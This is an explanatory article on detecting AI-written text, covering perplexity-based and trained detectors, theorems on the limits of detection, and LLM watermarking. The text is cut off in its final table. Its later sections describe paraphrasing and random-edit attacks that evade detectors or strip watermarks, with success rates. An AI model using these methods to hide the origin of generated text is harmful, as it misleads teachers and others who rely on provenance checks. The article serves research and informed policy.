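# Detecting AI-generated text: how detectors work, and whether reliable detection is possible

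## How detectors work, from GLTR to OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

AI-text detection means determining whether a person or a large language model (LLM) wrote a passage. An LLM is a program that is trained on a very large body of human writing and produces text by predicting one word or word-piece at a time. GLTR, a tool that helps readers inspect suspicious text, dates from 2019, but public interest in detection grew after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and students began handing in essays it had written. In January 2023 alone, Princeton student Edward Tian put GPTZero online, Stanford University researchers published DetectGPT, and OpenAI released its own classifier, which it withdrew that July. Whether detection can be reliable has been in dispute ever since, with arguments that include both theorems about every possible detector and measurements of particular ones.

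Some detection methods need the help of the company that runs the LLM. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, separates methods that the company must prepare in advance from methods that anyone can apply afterwards. A watermark is a statistical signal that the company places in the model's output so that a holder of the key can recognise it. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposed retrieval, in which the company stores everything its model writes and searches the store for a close match to the suspect text.

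A detector that has only a text's wording to work from can be zero-shot or trained. A zero-shot detector computes a score from a language model's probabilities and needs no labelled examples. A trained detector is a classifier fitted to many texts labelled "human" or "AI". GLTR and DetectGPT are zero-shot methods, OpenAI's classifier was trained, and GPTZero has moved from one approach to the other.

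### Perplexity, thresholds and errors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model can also be run on existing text to find the probability it gives to each token that comes next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole passage, p(x). This product is tiny for any passage of normal length, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives log p(x).

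Perplexity turns this sum into a figure that does not grow with length. For a passage of N tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\log p(x)\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Low perplexity means predictable wording. GPTZero's maker gives the example that after "Hi there, I am an AI", "assistant" has low perplexity and "potato" has a much higher one (Tian, in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*).

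Every detector of this type gives a text a score and flags the text if the score is above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Because the scores of human and AI texts overlap, moving the threshold cannot improve both rates. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human-written texts but misses more AI-written ones.

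To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no school could use because the detector would wrongly flag a third or half of all human writers. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the false positive rate at a low value and reporting how much AI text the detector still flags. They used 1%, and thought even that was probably too high in practice.

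### Zero-shot detectors: GLTR and DetectGPT

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) builds on a difference between how programs and people choose words. To produce fluent text, most systems draw from the small group of tokens with the highest probabilities, and some discard everything below the top 40. People have no such restriction and occasionally use a word that a model ranks in the thousands.

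GLTR uses a language model to compute each word's probability, its rank among all the candidates, and the entropy of the prediction, which measures how widely the model spread its probability across the candidates. It colours words green if they rank in the top 10, yellow if they rank in the top 100, red if they rank in the top 1,000, and purple if they rank lower. A sample from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, was almost entirely green and yellow, with no purple. A *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract had far more red and purple.

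Gehrmann and colleagues tested the idea on 50 articles from each of six sources, three human-written and three machine-generated. A classifier that used only the share of words in each colour reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for average probability and 0.63 for word counts. Human texts used words outside the model's top 100 predictions about 2.4 times as often as generated texts did.

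GLTR leaves the judgement to the reader, so its test with human readers matters more. Thirty-five students in a university course on language processing judged five texts without GLTR's colours and then five with them. Their accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. However, three of every five texts were machine-written, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%, better than the group managed unaided. The coloured round also always came second, after a short tutorial, so some of the gain may be due to practice. Still, the unaided score shows that by 2019 even students of the subject could hardly tell GPT-2's text and a newspaper's automated reports from human-written journalism by reading alone.

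Raw predictability is a blunt instrument, because it depends on the subject as well as on the author. A passage about something obscure gets a low probability whoever wrote it, and a string of stock phrases gets a high one. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, dealt with this by comparing each passage with slightly altered copies of itself. The score is

$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

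where x is the passage, the k terms x̃ᵢ are the altered copies, and p is the probability under the scoring model. To make a copy, the program blanks out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, and T5, a model trained to fill gaps, supplies replacements. The scoring model then rates the original and all the copies. A large drop from the original to the copies suggests that the model wrote the passage. Mitchell and colleagues also divide the score by the standard deviation of the copies' log probabilities, which adds about 0.02 to the AUROC.

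Suppose two passages both have a log probability of −250, but the altered copies of one average −265 and those of the other average −251. A detector that thresholds log p(x) cannot separate the passages, while DetectGPT gives them scores of 15 and 1 before the division.

AI text should show the larger drop because a model builds a passage by choosing, at each step, mostly from tokens to which it gives high probability. The resulting wording is close to the most probable one under that model for roughly that content, so when another program substitutes an equally sensible wording, the probability usually falls. A human author chooses words for reasons unrelated to the model, so small changes to human text sometimes raise the probability and sometimes lower it.

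Some calculus makes the picture more exact. Write f for log p, and let z be a small random step with mean zero and unit variance in each direction. To second order, the average of f(x+z) is f(x) + ½ tr(H), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at x and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. It follows that

$$f(x)-\mathbb{E}\,f(x+z)\approx-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The left side has the form of DetectGPT's score. At a peak the second derivatives are negative, which makes the score positive. Text is discrete, so Mitchell and colleagues treat T5's rewrites as small moves in a space of meanings. The derivation is therefore an interpretation of the score, and the evidence for the method is experimental. They compared 500 news articles with text from four models, and the drop was consistently larger for the models' text.

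The best-known result concerns fake news articles from GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95 on them, compared with 0.81 for the strongest earlier zero-shot method, which averages the logarithm of each token's rank. The advantage varied with the type of text. Averaged over five models, the figures were 0.97 against 0.87 for news, 0.92 against 0.87 for Wikipedia-style paragraphs, and 0.97 against 0.96 for short stories. On Wikipedia-style paragraphs from GPT-NeoX alone, DetectGPT scored only 0.79.

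Nearly all of these figures come from a favourable setting, where the model that wrote the text also scores it. When Mitchell and colleagues used GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J to score one another's output, the AUROC fell. This seriously restricts the method, because a teacher with a suspicious essay does not know which model to suspect, and outsiders could not obtain the probabilities it needs from ChatGPT, the most likely candidate in 2023. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the scoring model has to rate every rewritten copy and accuracy kept improving up to about 100 copies. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) removed most of that computation by using a related score that needs no separately rewritten copies.

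The scoring model has remained the weak point. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, tested Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that compares the predictions of two language models, on text from four commercial LLMs of late 2025. On scientific abstracts, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.53 and Binoculars 0.40, no better than guessing. On essays they scored 0.73 and 0.84. Adam and colleagues attribute the failures to the age of the scoring models (Binoculars used Llama 2, from 2023). Most of them work for GPTZero, which sells a competing product, but their explanation fits what Mitchell and colleagues had already seen with mismatched models. Researchers are still developing zero-shot detectors. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) reports an average score of 91.77% on the DetectRL benchmark, ahead of Binoculars, using small Llama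 3.2 models for scoring.

### GPTZero and OpenAI's classifier

Tian put GPTZero online on 2 January 2023. More than 30,000 people tried it within a week, according to Michigan Public (2023), and the traffic crashed the app. (Tian later gave the first week's total as half a million users.) The original version used perplexity and "burstiness". As a rule of thumb, a perplexity above 85 meant the author was more likely than not human. GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* defines burstiness as how much the perplexity varies over the document. A person may follow a plain sentence with an odd one, while a language model applies the same procedure to every word, so the perplexity of its sentences stays more even. Burstiness was a sensible addition because a person can easily write one predictable sentence by accident but is less likely to write two pages of them.

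GPTZero dropped both measures in autumn 2023 and became a trained detector. According to Adam and colleagues, the current system classifies documents as human, AI or mixed, and also rates each sentence. The mixed class removes an ambiguity in two-class detection, where a score of 50% could mean either high confidence that AI wrote half of the text or 50% confidence that AI wrote all of it. Dina (2026) reported in June, in *Superhuman buys GPTZero*, that the company had found a buyer in Superhuman, formerly Grammarly.

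Trained classifiers have their own weakness because they overfit to the texts they were trained on. Mitchell and colleagues compared DetectGPT with detectors that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output. The trained detectors did about as well as DetectGPT on English news and clearly worse on English medical writing, and they failed altogether on German.

OpenAI had the same difficulty with the classifier it released on 31 January 2023. The company had fine-tuned a language model on pairs of texts on the same topic, one written by a human and one by AI. The human texts came from sources such as the company's training data and answers people had written for an earlier project, and the AI texts came from several organisations' LLMs. OpenAI set the threshold so that the public tool would mark a text as "likely AI-written" only when the classifier was very confident. The Decoder reported an AUROC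 of 0.97 on held-out text, but only 0.66 on a harder "challenge set" of English texts. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9% on the challenge set.

The chance that AI wrote a flagged essay depends on those two rates and on the share of all essays that AI wrote. If AI wrote 20 of 100 essays, the classifier would flag about 5 of those 20 (26%) and about 7 of the 80 human ones (9%). More than half of the roughly 12 flagged essays would therefore be students' own work. The classifier would also miss about 15 of the 20 AI essays, so the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a student wrote the essay.

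| AI-written essays in 100 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 8.6 | 87% |
| 20 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 58% |
| 50 | 13.0 | 4.5 | 26% |

At these rates, a flag is more likely to be wrong than right when AI wrote fewer than about 26 in 100 essays. The main cause is the false positive rate. If it were 1% and the true positive rate stayed at 26%, the class with 20 AI essays would produce about 5 correct flags and fewer than 1 false one. The calculation assumes that student essays resemble OpenAI's challenge set, which they may not, but for any detector that makes mistakes, the chance that a flag is correct depends on the share of essays written by AI.

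OpenAI was open about the tool's limits. Jan Leike, then head of its alignment team, told Fortune (2023) that the method "is imperfect and it will be wrong sometimes", and the company advised against using it as the main basis for a decision. The tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, did much worse outside English, and could give wrong answers with extremely high confidence when a text differed from its training data. People could also edit AI text to avoid detection. OpenAI also noted that no classifier can determine whether a person or an AI wrote a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, because the correct list is always the same.

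GPTZero's early publicity was bolder. It classified 99% of human articles and 85% of AI articles correctly, by its own account as Times Higher Education relayed it. That amounts to a true positive rate of 85% at a false positive rate of 1%. Krishna and colleagues tested the 2023 detectors at the same false positive rate, on continuations of Wikipedia articles that nobody had altered, and found true positive rates far below that:

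| Model that wrote the text | DetectGPT | OpenAI's classifier | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 70.3% | 21.6% | 13.9% |
| OPT (13 billion) | 14.3% | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 (175 billion) | 0% | 30.0% | 7.1% |

DetectGPT had scored well on AUROC, which averages performance across thresholds, but it flagged none of the GPT-3.5 texts in the table once the threshold was set to avoid flagging human writers. Detection rates also vary by task. On long answers to questions, OpenAI's classifier flagged 59.2% of GPT-2's texts and 40.5% of GPT-3.5's. All of these figures describe detectors that have since been withdrawn, replaced or improved on.

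OpenAI took its classifier down on 20 July 2023, citing a "low rate of accuracy", and said it was researching better ways to establish where a text comes from. Universities were already using detectors. Times Higher Education noted in its report on the withdrawal that the detector from Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, had processed 65 million essays in three months.

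## The mathematical limit on detecting unmarked text, and the reply

The detectors of 2023 made many mistakes that a better detector might have avoided. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved an upper limit on how well any detector can do, including detectors nobody has built yet. The limit matters most for unmarked text, meaning AI text with no deliberate signal added. The limit depends only on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing.

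### Total variation distance

Imagine a list of every possible text, with two probabilities beside each one: the probability that a human writer produces it and the probability that the model does. Call the first distribution H and the second M. For any set of texts, E, each distribution gives a probability that a text falls in the set, and TV is the largest gap between the two:

$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H)=\max_{E}\,\bigl|P_M(E)-P_H(E)\bigr|$$

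A TV of 0 means the distributions are identical, and a TV of 1 means they have no overlap. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that essays differ only in how they open:

| Opening | Human essays | AI essays |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 20% | 10% |
| Anecdote | 30% | 30% |
| General statement | 50% | 60% |

The largest gap for any set of openings is 10 percentage points, so TV is 0.1. The smaller figures from each row add up to an overlap of 90%, and TV is the remaining 10%.

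In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) uses the overlap to explain why some errors are unavoidable. If half of all essays are AI-written, the best strategy is to name the likelier source for each essay. This strategy is wrong in ½(1 − TV) of cases, or 45% in the example, which is barely better than a coin toss. Detection without errors requires a TV of 1, which means that neither source could produce a text that the other could.

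### The theorem

The proof takes two steps. Any detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of texts. The true positive rate is M's probability for that set, and the false positive rate is H's probability for the same set. Since no set has a gap larger than TV,

$$\text{true positive rate}\le\text{false positive rate}+\mathrm{TV}$$

If x is the false positive rate, the true positive rate can never exceed x + TV, or 1. Since AUROC is the area under the curve of these two rates, integrating this ceiling gives the theorem:

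$$\text{AUROC}\le\int_0^1\min(x+\mathrm{TV},\,1)\,dx=\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

| TV | AUROC is at most | AI text caught at a 1% false positive rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.549 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

An AUROC of 0.9, which would still be too low for many uses, requires a TV of at least 0.55.

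These figures are ceilings, and even the best detector may fall well short of them. In the example with three openings, the best AUROC is 0.565 rather than 0.595. To keep false positives at 1%, a detector could flag only one in fifty of the essays that open with a general statement, and it would catch 1.2% of the AI essays rather than 11%. But no lower ceiling would hold in every case, because for any distribution of human writing, Sadasivan and colleagues construct an AI distribution that reaches the limit exactly. At a TV of 0.1, a tenth of that model's output is text no human would ever write, and a detector can catch it without flagging any human writing.

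The theorem applies whether H is the writing of all humans, of one group or of one person, and M can be the output of a model trained to imitate that writing. Programs that generate text use a pseudorandom number generator, whose output is determined entirely by a starting number called the seed. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who developed a well-known watermark, argued in an objection to the theorem that a model can therefore produce only a limited collection of texts, none of which a human is likely to write. TV would then be almost 1, and the theorem would place almost no limit on detection. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that a detector could hardly exploit this without knowing the seed. They proved a second version of the theorem for detectors that run in a feasible amount of time. In this version, pseudorandomness from a good generator raises the limit on detector performance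 by only a negligible amount.

### Do better models bring TV down?

The theorem does not give the TV of any actual model. The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the premise that TV falls as models improve. An early version of the paper presented its theory as "Impossibility Results for Reliable Detection", while the current version uses the term "hardness". "Hardness" is more accurate because the premise rests on limited experiments.

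In the first, Sadasivan and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for sequences, on artificial data. Across different vocabularies and sequence lengths, larger networks consistently came closer to the data's distribution. Real language has far too many possible passages to compare one by one, so they sorted tokens into five classes and compared the resulting sequences from human text with those from GPT-2 models of several sizes. The estimated TV was again smaller for larger models.

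The early version estimated TV differently, by training a classifier on short passages of 25 to 100 tokens and subtracting its false positive rate from its true positive rate. The estimates fell from the smallest GPT-2 model to the largest. The pattern was less consistent among three GPT-3 models. Curie, the most capable, had the lowest TV on web text, but Babbage, the middle model, had a higher TV than Ada, the weakest.

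Both methods can only underestimate TV, so their estimates are lower bounds. Grouping discards information. For example, if the essays above were sorted into just two classes, "anecdote" and "anything else", the figures would be 30% and 70% for both human and AI essays, and the measured TV would drop from 0.1 to 0. A trained classifier finds one gap between the distributions, but a better classifier might find a larger one. A lower bound that falls as models grow is some evidence that TV is falling, but the true TV could have stayed the same while the differences became harder to find.

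There is also a theoretical case for the premise. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) bases it on Pinsker's inequality,

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse the model predicts human text than a perfect predictor would. Training to predict human text pushes this quantity down, and if it reached zero, TV would have to be zero as well. However, the divergence adds up over the tokens of a passage. To guarantee a TV of 0.1 or less for a passage of 300 tokens, the total must be at most 0.02, or about 0.00007 per token. A model could be an excellent predictor of the next word and still be far from that. *Uncertainty in Authorship* acknowledges that the structure of language models may prevent a perfect match, but expects better designs to keep narrowing the gap, and treats convergence on human text as the goal of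 training.

That was a fair description of GPT-2, which learned only to imitate text. It fits today's chat models less well, because their makers also train them to give answers people find helpful, and a helpful answer need not resemble typical human writing. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a writing assistant for people with moderate English. If the assistant works well, it writes differently from its users, which should make its text easier to detect. TV could therefore rise as models become more useful, at least for some tasks and writers.

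Someone who wants to avoid detection can also try to lower TV. Sadasivan and colleagues used other programs to reword AI text. At a 1% false positive rate, the true positive rate then fell from 99.3% to 9.7% for a watermark detector and from 100% to 60% for a classifier OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output. The AUROC of zero-shot detectors fell from 0.965 to 0.252. Human raters still thought 89% of the repeatedly reworded passages were well written. The tests measured particular detectors, so we cannot infer from the results how small TV had become.

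### The reply: more text from the same source

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the theorem, but in a 2024 paper at the machine learning conference ICML they reply that a detector may have more than one text to examine. Their argument works even if TV is small. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time is hard to tell from a fair one after a single toss but easy to tell after a few thousand. Similarly, if n texts all come from one source, detection depends on the TV between collections of n texts, TVₙ, which grows with n.

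How quickly it grows takes only a few lines to work out. The overlap, 1 − TV, is the sum over all texts of the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so the overlap is at most

$$B=\sum_x\sqrt{P_M(x)\,P_H(x)}$$

When samples are independent their probabilities multiply, and B for a collection of n texts is simply Bⁿ. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) also shows that B is at most √(1 − TV²). Together these give

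$$1-\mathrm{TV}_n\le(1-\mathrm{TV}^2)^{n/2}$$

If the TV for single texts is 0.1, the right side is 0.99 raised to the power n/2, which falls below 0.1 at about 460 samples. The combined TV is then at least 0.9, and the best detector has an AUROC of at least 0.95. With only one text, no detector could have an AUROC above 0.595.

The overlap shrinks exponentially as samples accumulate, but the number of samples needed grows as 1/TV². Halving TV from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the sufficient number to about 1,840, and a TV of 0.01 raises it to about 46,000. Ghosal and colleagues overstate the requirement when they describe it as growing exponentially with the overlap. Still, detection that is "always possible" can require an impractical amount of text.

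The theorem in the paper has a flaw in its wording. For a target AUROC of ε, it gives the number of samples as

$$n=\Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{TV}^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\right)$$

The symbol Ω means "at least on the order of", so the formula, read literally, gives the number of samples that detection requires. Showing that detection is possible takes a number that is sufficient. The proof in the appendix provides one through the bound TVₙ ≥ 1 − 2exp(−n·TV²/2), which implies that about 600 samples are enough at a TV of 0.1. Sometimes far fewer are enough. If a tenth of a model's output consists of texts no human would write, 22 independent samples have a 90% chance of including at least one.

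Chakraborty and colleagues also ran experiments, which give good evidence that length helps in practice. The experiments used news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and continuations of them by several models. OpenAI's older trained detectors and a commercial tool called ZeroGPT improved from an AUROC of around 0.5 on the shortest passages to around 0.9 on the longest. Automatic rewording reduced performance by about 15%, but longer passages were still easier to classify.

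Two other results are harder to interpret. In one, the estimated AUROC of the best possible detector rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. But most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection of 500 passages, so even two collections of human writing would seem to have little overlap. In the other, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent text would have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81. Something besides the extra evidence probably contributed, perhaps the reuse of passages in several pairs.

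### One essay is not many samples

All of this assumes independent samples. Chakraborty and colleagues sometimes count sentences as samples, but Sadasivan and colleagues object that the sentences of a document are not independent. A teacher also can't easily ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. Even if the sentences were independent, with a TV of 0.1 each, the inequality above would guarantee a combined TV of only about 0.4 for a 100-sentence essay.

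They also extended their theorem to dependent samples by dividing a document into L groups, such as topics, with cⱼ sentences in group j. A number ρⱼ between 0 and 1 describes how strongly each sentence depends on the earlier ones in its group, and a larger ρⱼ raises the number of sentences needed. When every ρⱼ is zero, the result reduces to the one for independent samples.

However, the proof works only if the total dependence, the sum of (cⱼ − 1)ρⱼ over all the groups, stays below n·TV/2. With a TV of 0.1 and ten sentences on each topic, ρ has to be less than about 0.06. Sentences in a coherent essay may well depend on one another more strongly than that, in which case the theorem does not apply, however long the essay is.

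More generally, Schnell points out that extra text can never make the best detector worse, but won't drive its errors towards zero unless it contains new differences between human and machine writing. OpenAI's list of prime numbers is an extreme case, since a detector can learn no more about the author from 1,000 primes than from ten. Schnell also sees no contradiction between the two theorems, because one describes what happens to detection as TV shrinks and the other describes how much evidence is needed to exploit whatever TV remains.

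The reply is most convincing for a social media account that may be a bot, which is the example Chakraborty and colleagues use. Such an account can have thousands of posts, which an investigator can examine together. But a human may write or edit some of them. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) includes this in a similar theorem, in which a human-like share α in the AI text reduces the effective distance to (1 − α)TV. If half of the content is human-like, an investigator needs about four times as many posts. For a single essay by a student whose other writing the teacher has never seen, n is 1 and the original limit applies.

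### Many kinds of human writer

Both theorems also treat human writing as one known distribution. Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language hardly share a single distribution. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, worked out the consequences for a university that checks single essays without knowing how each student normally writes.

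Consider the students whose own writing is within a TV of δ from the AI's. For each of them, the inequality from the first theorem applies separately. A detector with a true positive rate of β must therefore wrongly flag each one's essays at a rate of at least β − δ. If these students make up a share π of the student body, then

$$\text{average false positive rate}\ge\pi(\beta-\delta)$$

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within a TV of 0.05 of the AI, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. The average false positive rate is then at least 7.5%, or about 750 false accusations if 10,000 students each submit an essay they wrote themselves. A student in that 10% faces a false positive rate of at least 75%, while everyone else may face none. If the university caps the false positive rate at 1% for every student, the detector can catch no more than 6% of AI essays.

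This limit would remain if every AI model stopped improving today, and it can hold even when the TV between AI text and the pooled writing of all students is large. It depends on how many students write like the AI, and how closely, which nobody has measured. Garland thinks it plausible that 5% to 20% of students at diverse universities are affected, partly because the detectors of 2023 so often flagged non-native English writers. That evidence is weak, since a poor detector may confuse two kinds of writing that a better one could separate. Garland accepts the same difficulty in estimating TV, because a classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV, while the argument needs TV to be small.

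Garland therefore recommends that universities measure false positive rates directly instead of estimating TV, using essays they know to be human, for each group of students and each type of assignment. They could also profile each student's writing from earlier work, so that an assessor could compare a suspect essay with that profile and have more evidence than a single text.

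## Can a watermark be made impossible to remove?

Detection of unmarked text is limited by how much AI writing already differs from human writing. The company that runs the model can add another difference by watermarking its output. The marked text may look just as human to a reader without the key, but the key holder can test for a pattern that human text would match only by accident. For the key holder, the total variation distance (TV) between marked and human text can be close to 1. The dispute about watermarks is therefore mainly about whether the pattern survives attempts to remove it.

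### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described the best-known scheme. Before the model chooses each token, a program hashes the previous token into a random-looking number that is always the same for that token. This number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.

In the simplest version, the model may use only green tokens. If the green and red lists are the same size, people who don't know them will choose green tokens about half the time, so their chance of writing 16 green tokens in a row is 1 in 65,536. But banning red tokens entirely damages the text. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but if "Obama" is red, the model has to write something else.

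The usual version only favours green tokens, by adding a constant, δ, to their scores before the model turns its scores into probabilities. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the choice was evenly split between a green token and a red one, the model now picks the green one 88% of the time. But a red token that had a probability of 99.9% still has at least 99.3%. The watermark therefore mostly affects places where several tokens are plausible.

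To check a text, the key holder recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens, which does not require the language model. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, and a vocabulary of which a share γ is green, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which G, the number of green tokens, exceeds the count expected in unmarked text. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green. Unmarked text would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the text has 150, z is 50/7.07, or about 7.1. Text written without knowledge of the lists has less than a one in a trillion chance of scoring that high.

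Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.003%. A 200-token text needs at least 129 green tokens to be flagged. They tested the scheme on about 500 news article continuations, each 200 tokens long, generated by a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The continuations had about 160 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. In most of the texts it missed, the model had little choice of words, typically because it was repeating memorised text.

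The false positive rate can be calculated from the randomness of the lists, without assumptions about how people write. This avoids the problem Garland described, because students who happen to write like an AI are no more likely than anyone else to choose green tokens. At a rate of 0.003%, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would expect 0.3 false flags, compared with 750 in Garland's example. Repetition can make the calculation wrong. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an essay that uses the full name fifty times gains fifty green tokens from one coincidence. Counting each pair of tokens only once prevents this.

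The watermark also withstands a fair amount of editing. Suppose all 1,000 tokens of a text are green, and an editor who knows the lists replaces 200 of them to turn as many tokens red as possible. Each replacement can be red and can also turn the next token red, because the next token's list depends on it. That still leaves 600 green tokens and a z of 6.3. An editor who doesn't know the lists would turn about half as many tokens red.

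### Why a strong watermark may be impossible

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked whether any scheme could withstand unlimited editing. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without a clear loss of quality. A weak watermark survives copying and pasting at a minimum, but resists only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words.

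Watermarks also differ in who can check them. Anyone can run the detector of a public watermark, while a secret-key watermark requires private information. Secrecy should help the defender, because attackers cannot check whether they have succeeded. Zhang and colleagues proved that strong watermarks of both kinds are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether one answer to a prompt is at least as good as another.
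- Small random changes have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long series of such changes can eventually lead from any good answer to any other.

The attacker does not have to preserve the meaning of the text. A student, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes different points. The attacker starts with the watermarked answer and makes small random changes, undoing any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the result no longer depends on the original text, much as the order of a well-shuffled deck no longer depends on its original order. It depends only on which answers are good and which changes are possible, and neither depends on the watermark's key.

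The detector now faces a text that is unrelated to its key, so it flags the text only at its false positive rate, ε. If d measures how much the position still depends on the starting point,

$$P(\text{watermark removed})\ge(1-\varepsilon)(1-d)$$

and d shrinks exponentially as the steps accumulate. A low false positive rate, which protects honest writers, therefore also ensures that the attack succeeds. The basic theorem guarantees only half of the maximum, (1 − ε)/2, because it applies the second assumption only to starting answers of at least median quality. With a false positive rate of 10%, that is a 45% chance of success. An extended version of the theorem comes close to the full 90%.

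The theorem does not give the number of steps the attacker needs. That number is proportional to the "mixing time", which is how long it takes for the result to stop depending on the starting point. If the mixing time were extremely long, the attack would be impractical.

The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a prescribed format. But no one can watermark that answer either, because a watermark uses a key to select a few of several good answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the assumption to hold wherever watermarking is possible. This is plausible but unproven, because the attack also needs to get from one good answer to another through a series of good answers.

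The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks. Zhang and colleagues think these can help keep AI text out of training data and make cheating or misinformation harder, though they would not stop a determined attacker.

They also tested the argument on 200-token news texts from Llama 2, an open model. They attacked the green-list scheme, a variant of it called Unigram that was designed to resist editing, and EXP, which preserves the model's word probabilities when averaged over all possible keys. GPT-4 then compared the altered texts with the originals, on a scale from −1 (it always strongly preferred the original) to +1 (it always strongly preferred the altered text).

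| Watermark | Average z before | Average z after | GPT-4's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

All three averages fell below 1.645, the threshold for a false positive rate of 5%. But texts unrelated to the key would have an average z of about 0, so the attack weakened the pattern without completely erasing it. The green-list texts averaged 1.63, so some of them were probably still above the threshold. The quality ratings are also lenient, since they cover only successful attacks and count a slight preference for the original as a tie.

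### Testing the assumptions

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested whether real attacks meet the two assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). To study the wandering, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them many times, and asked an LLM which answer the altered text had come from. If the starting point no longer mattered, the LLM would be right about half the time. In 4,555 such tests, the first LLM identified the origin in 98.8% of cases, and two stronger ones resolved the remaining 53.

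This is good evidence that the attacks fell far short of full mixing. It is weaker evidence that watermarks survive, because a story may keep its characters and plot, and so remain traceable, after its wording no longer favours green tokens. Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that paths connect all good answers, since a text halfway between *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would probably be a muddle. But an attacker who starts with one story only needs to reach a version of it that the detector no longer flags.

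The researchers collected 795 human comparisons of altered texts with their originals and used them to test automatic judges of text quality. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score of 77.4%, a measure that balances wrong approvals against missed ones. It was too expensive for long attacks, so the attacks used a judge that scored 69.8%. A judge's mistakes matter more in a long attack because each wrong approval can leave the text slightly worse.

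The most direct evidence comes from Harel-Canada and colleagues, who tried seven methods of altering text on three watermarks: the green-list scheme, SIR and Adaptive. The last two also take account of meaning. The methods removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases on average. Ten volunteers then compared the originals with up to 20 successful results from each combination of method and watermark. They judged about 60% of the altered texts to be worse, and excluding these reduced the success rate to 10.5%.

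| Watermark | Removed, average of seven methods | After human review | Best method, after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 24% | 10% | 23% |
| SIR | 44% | 17% | 49% |
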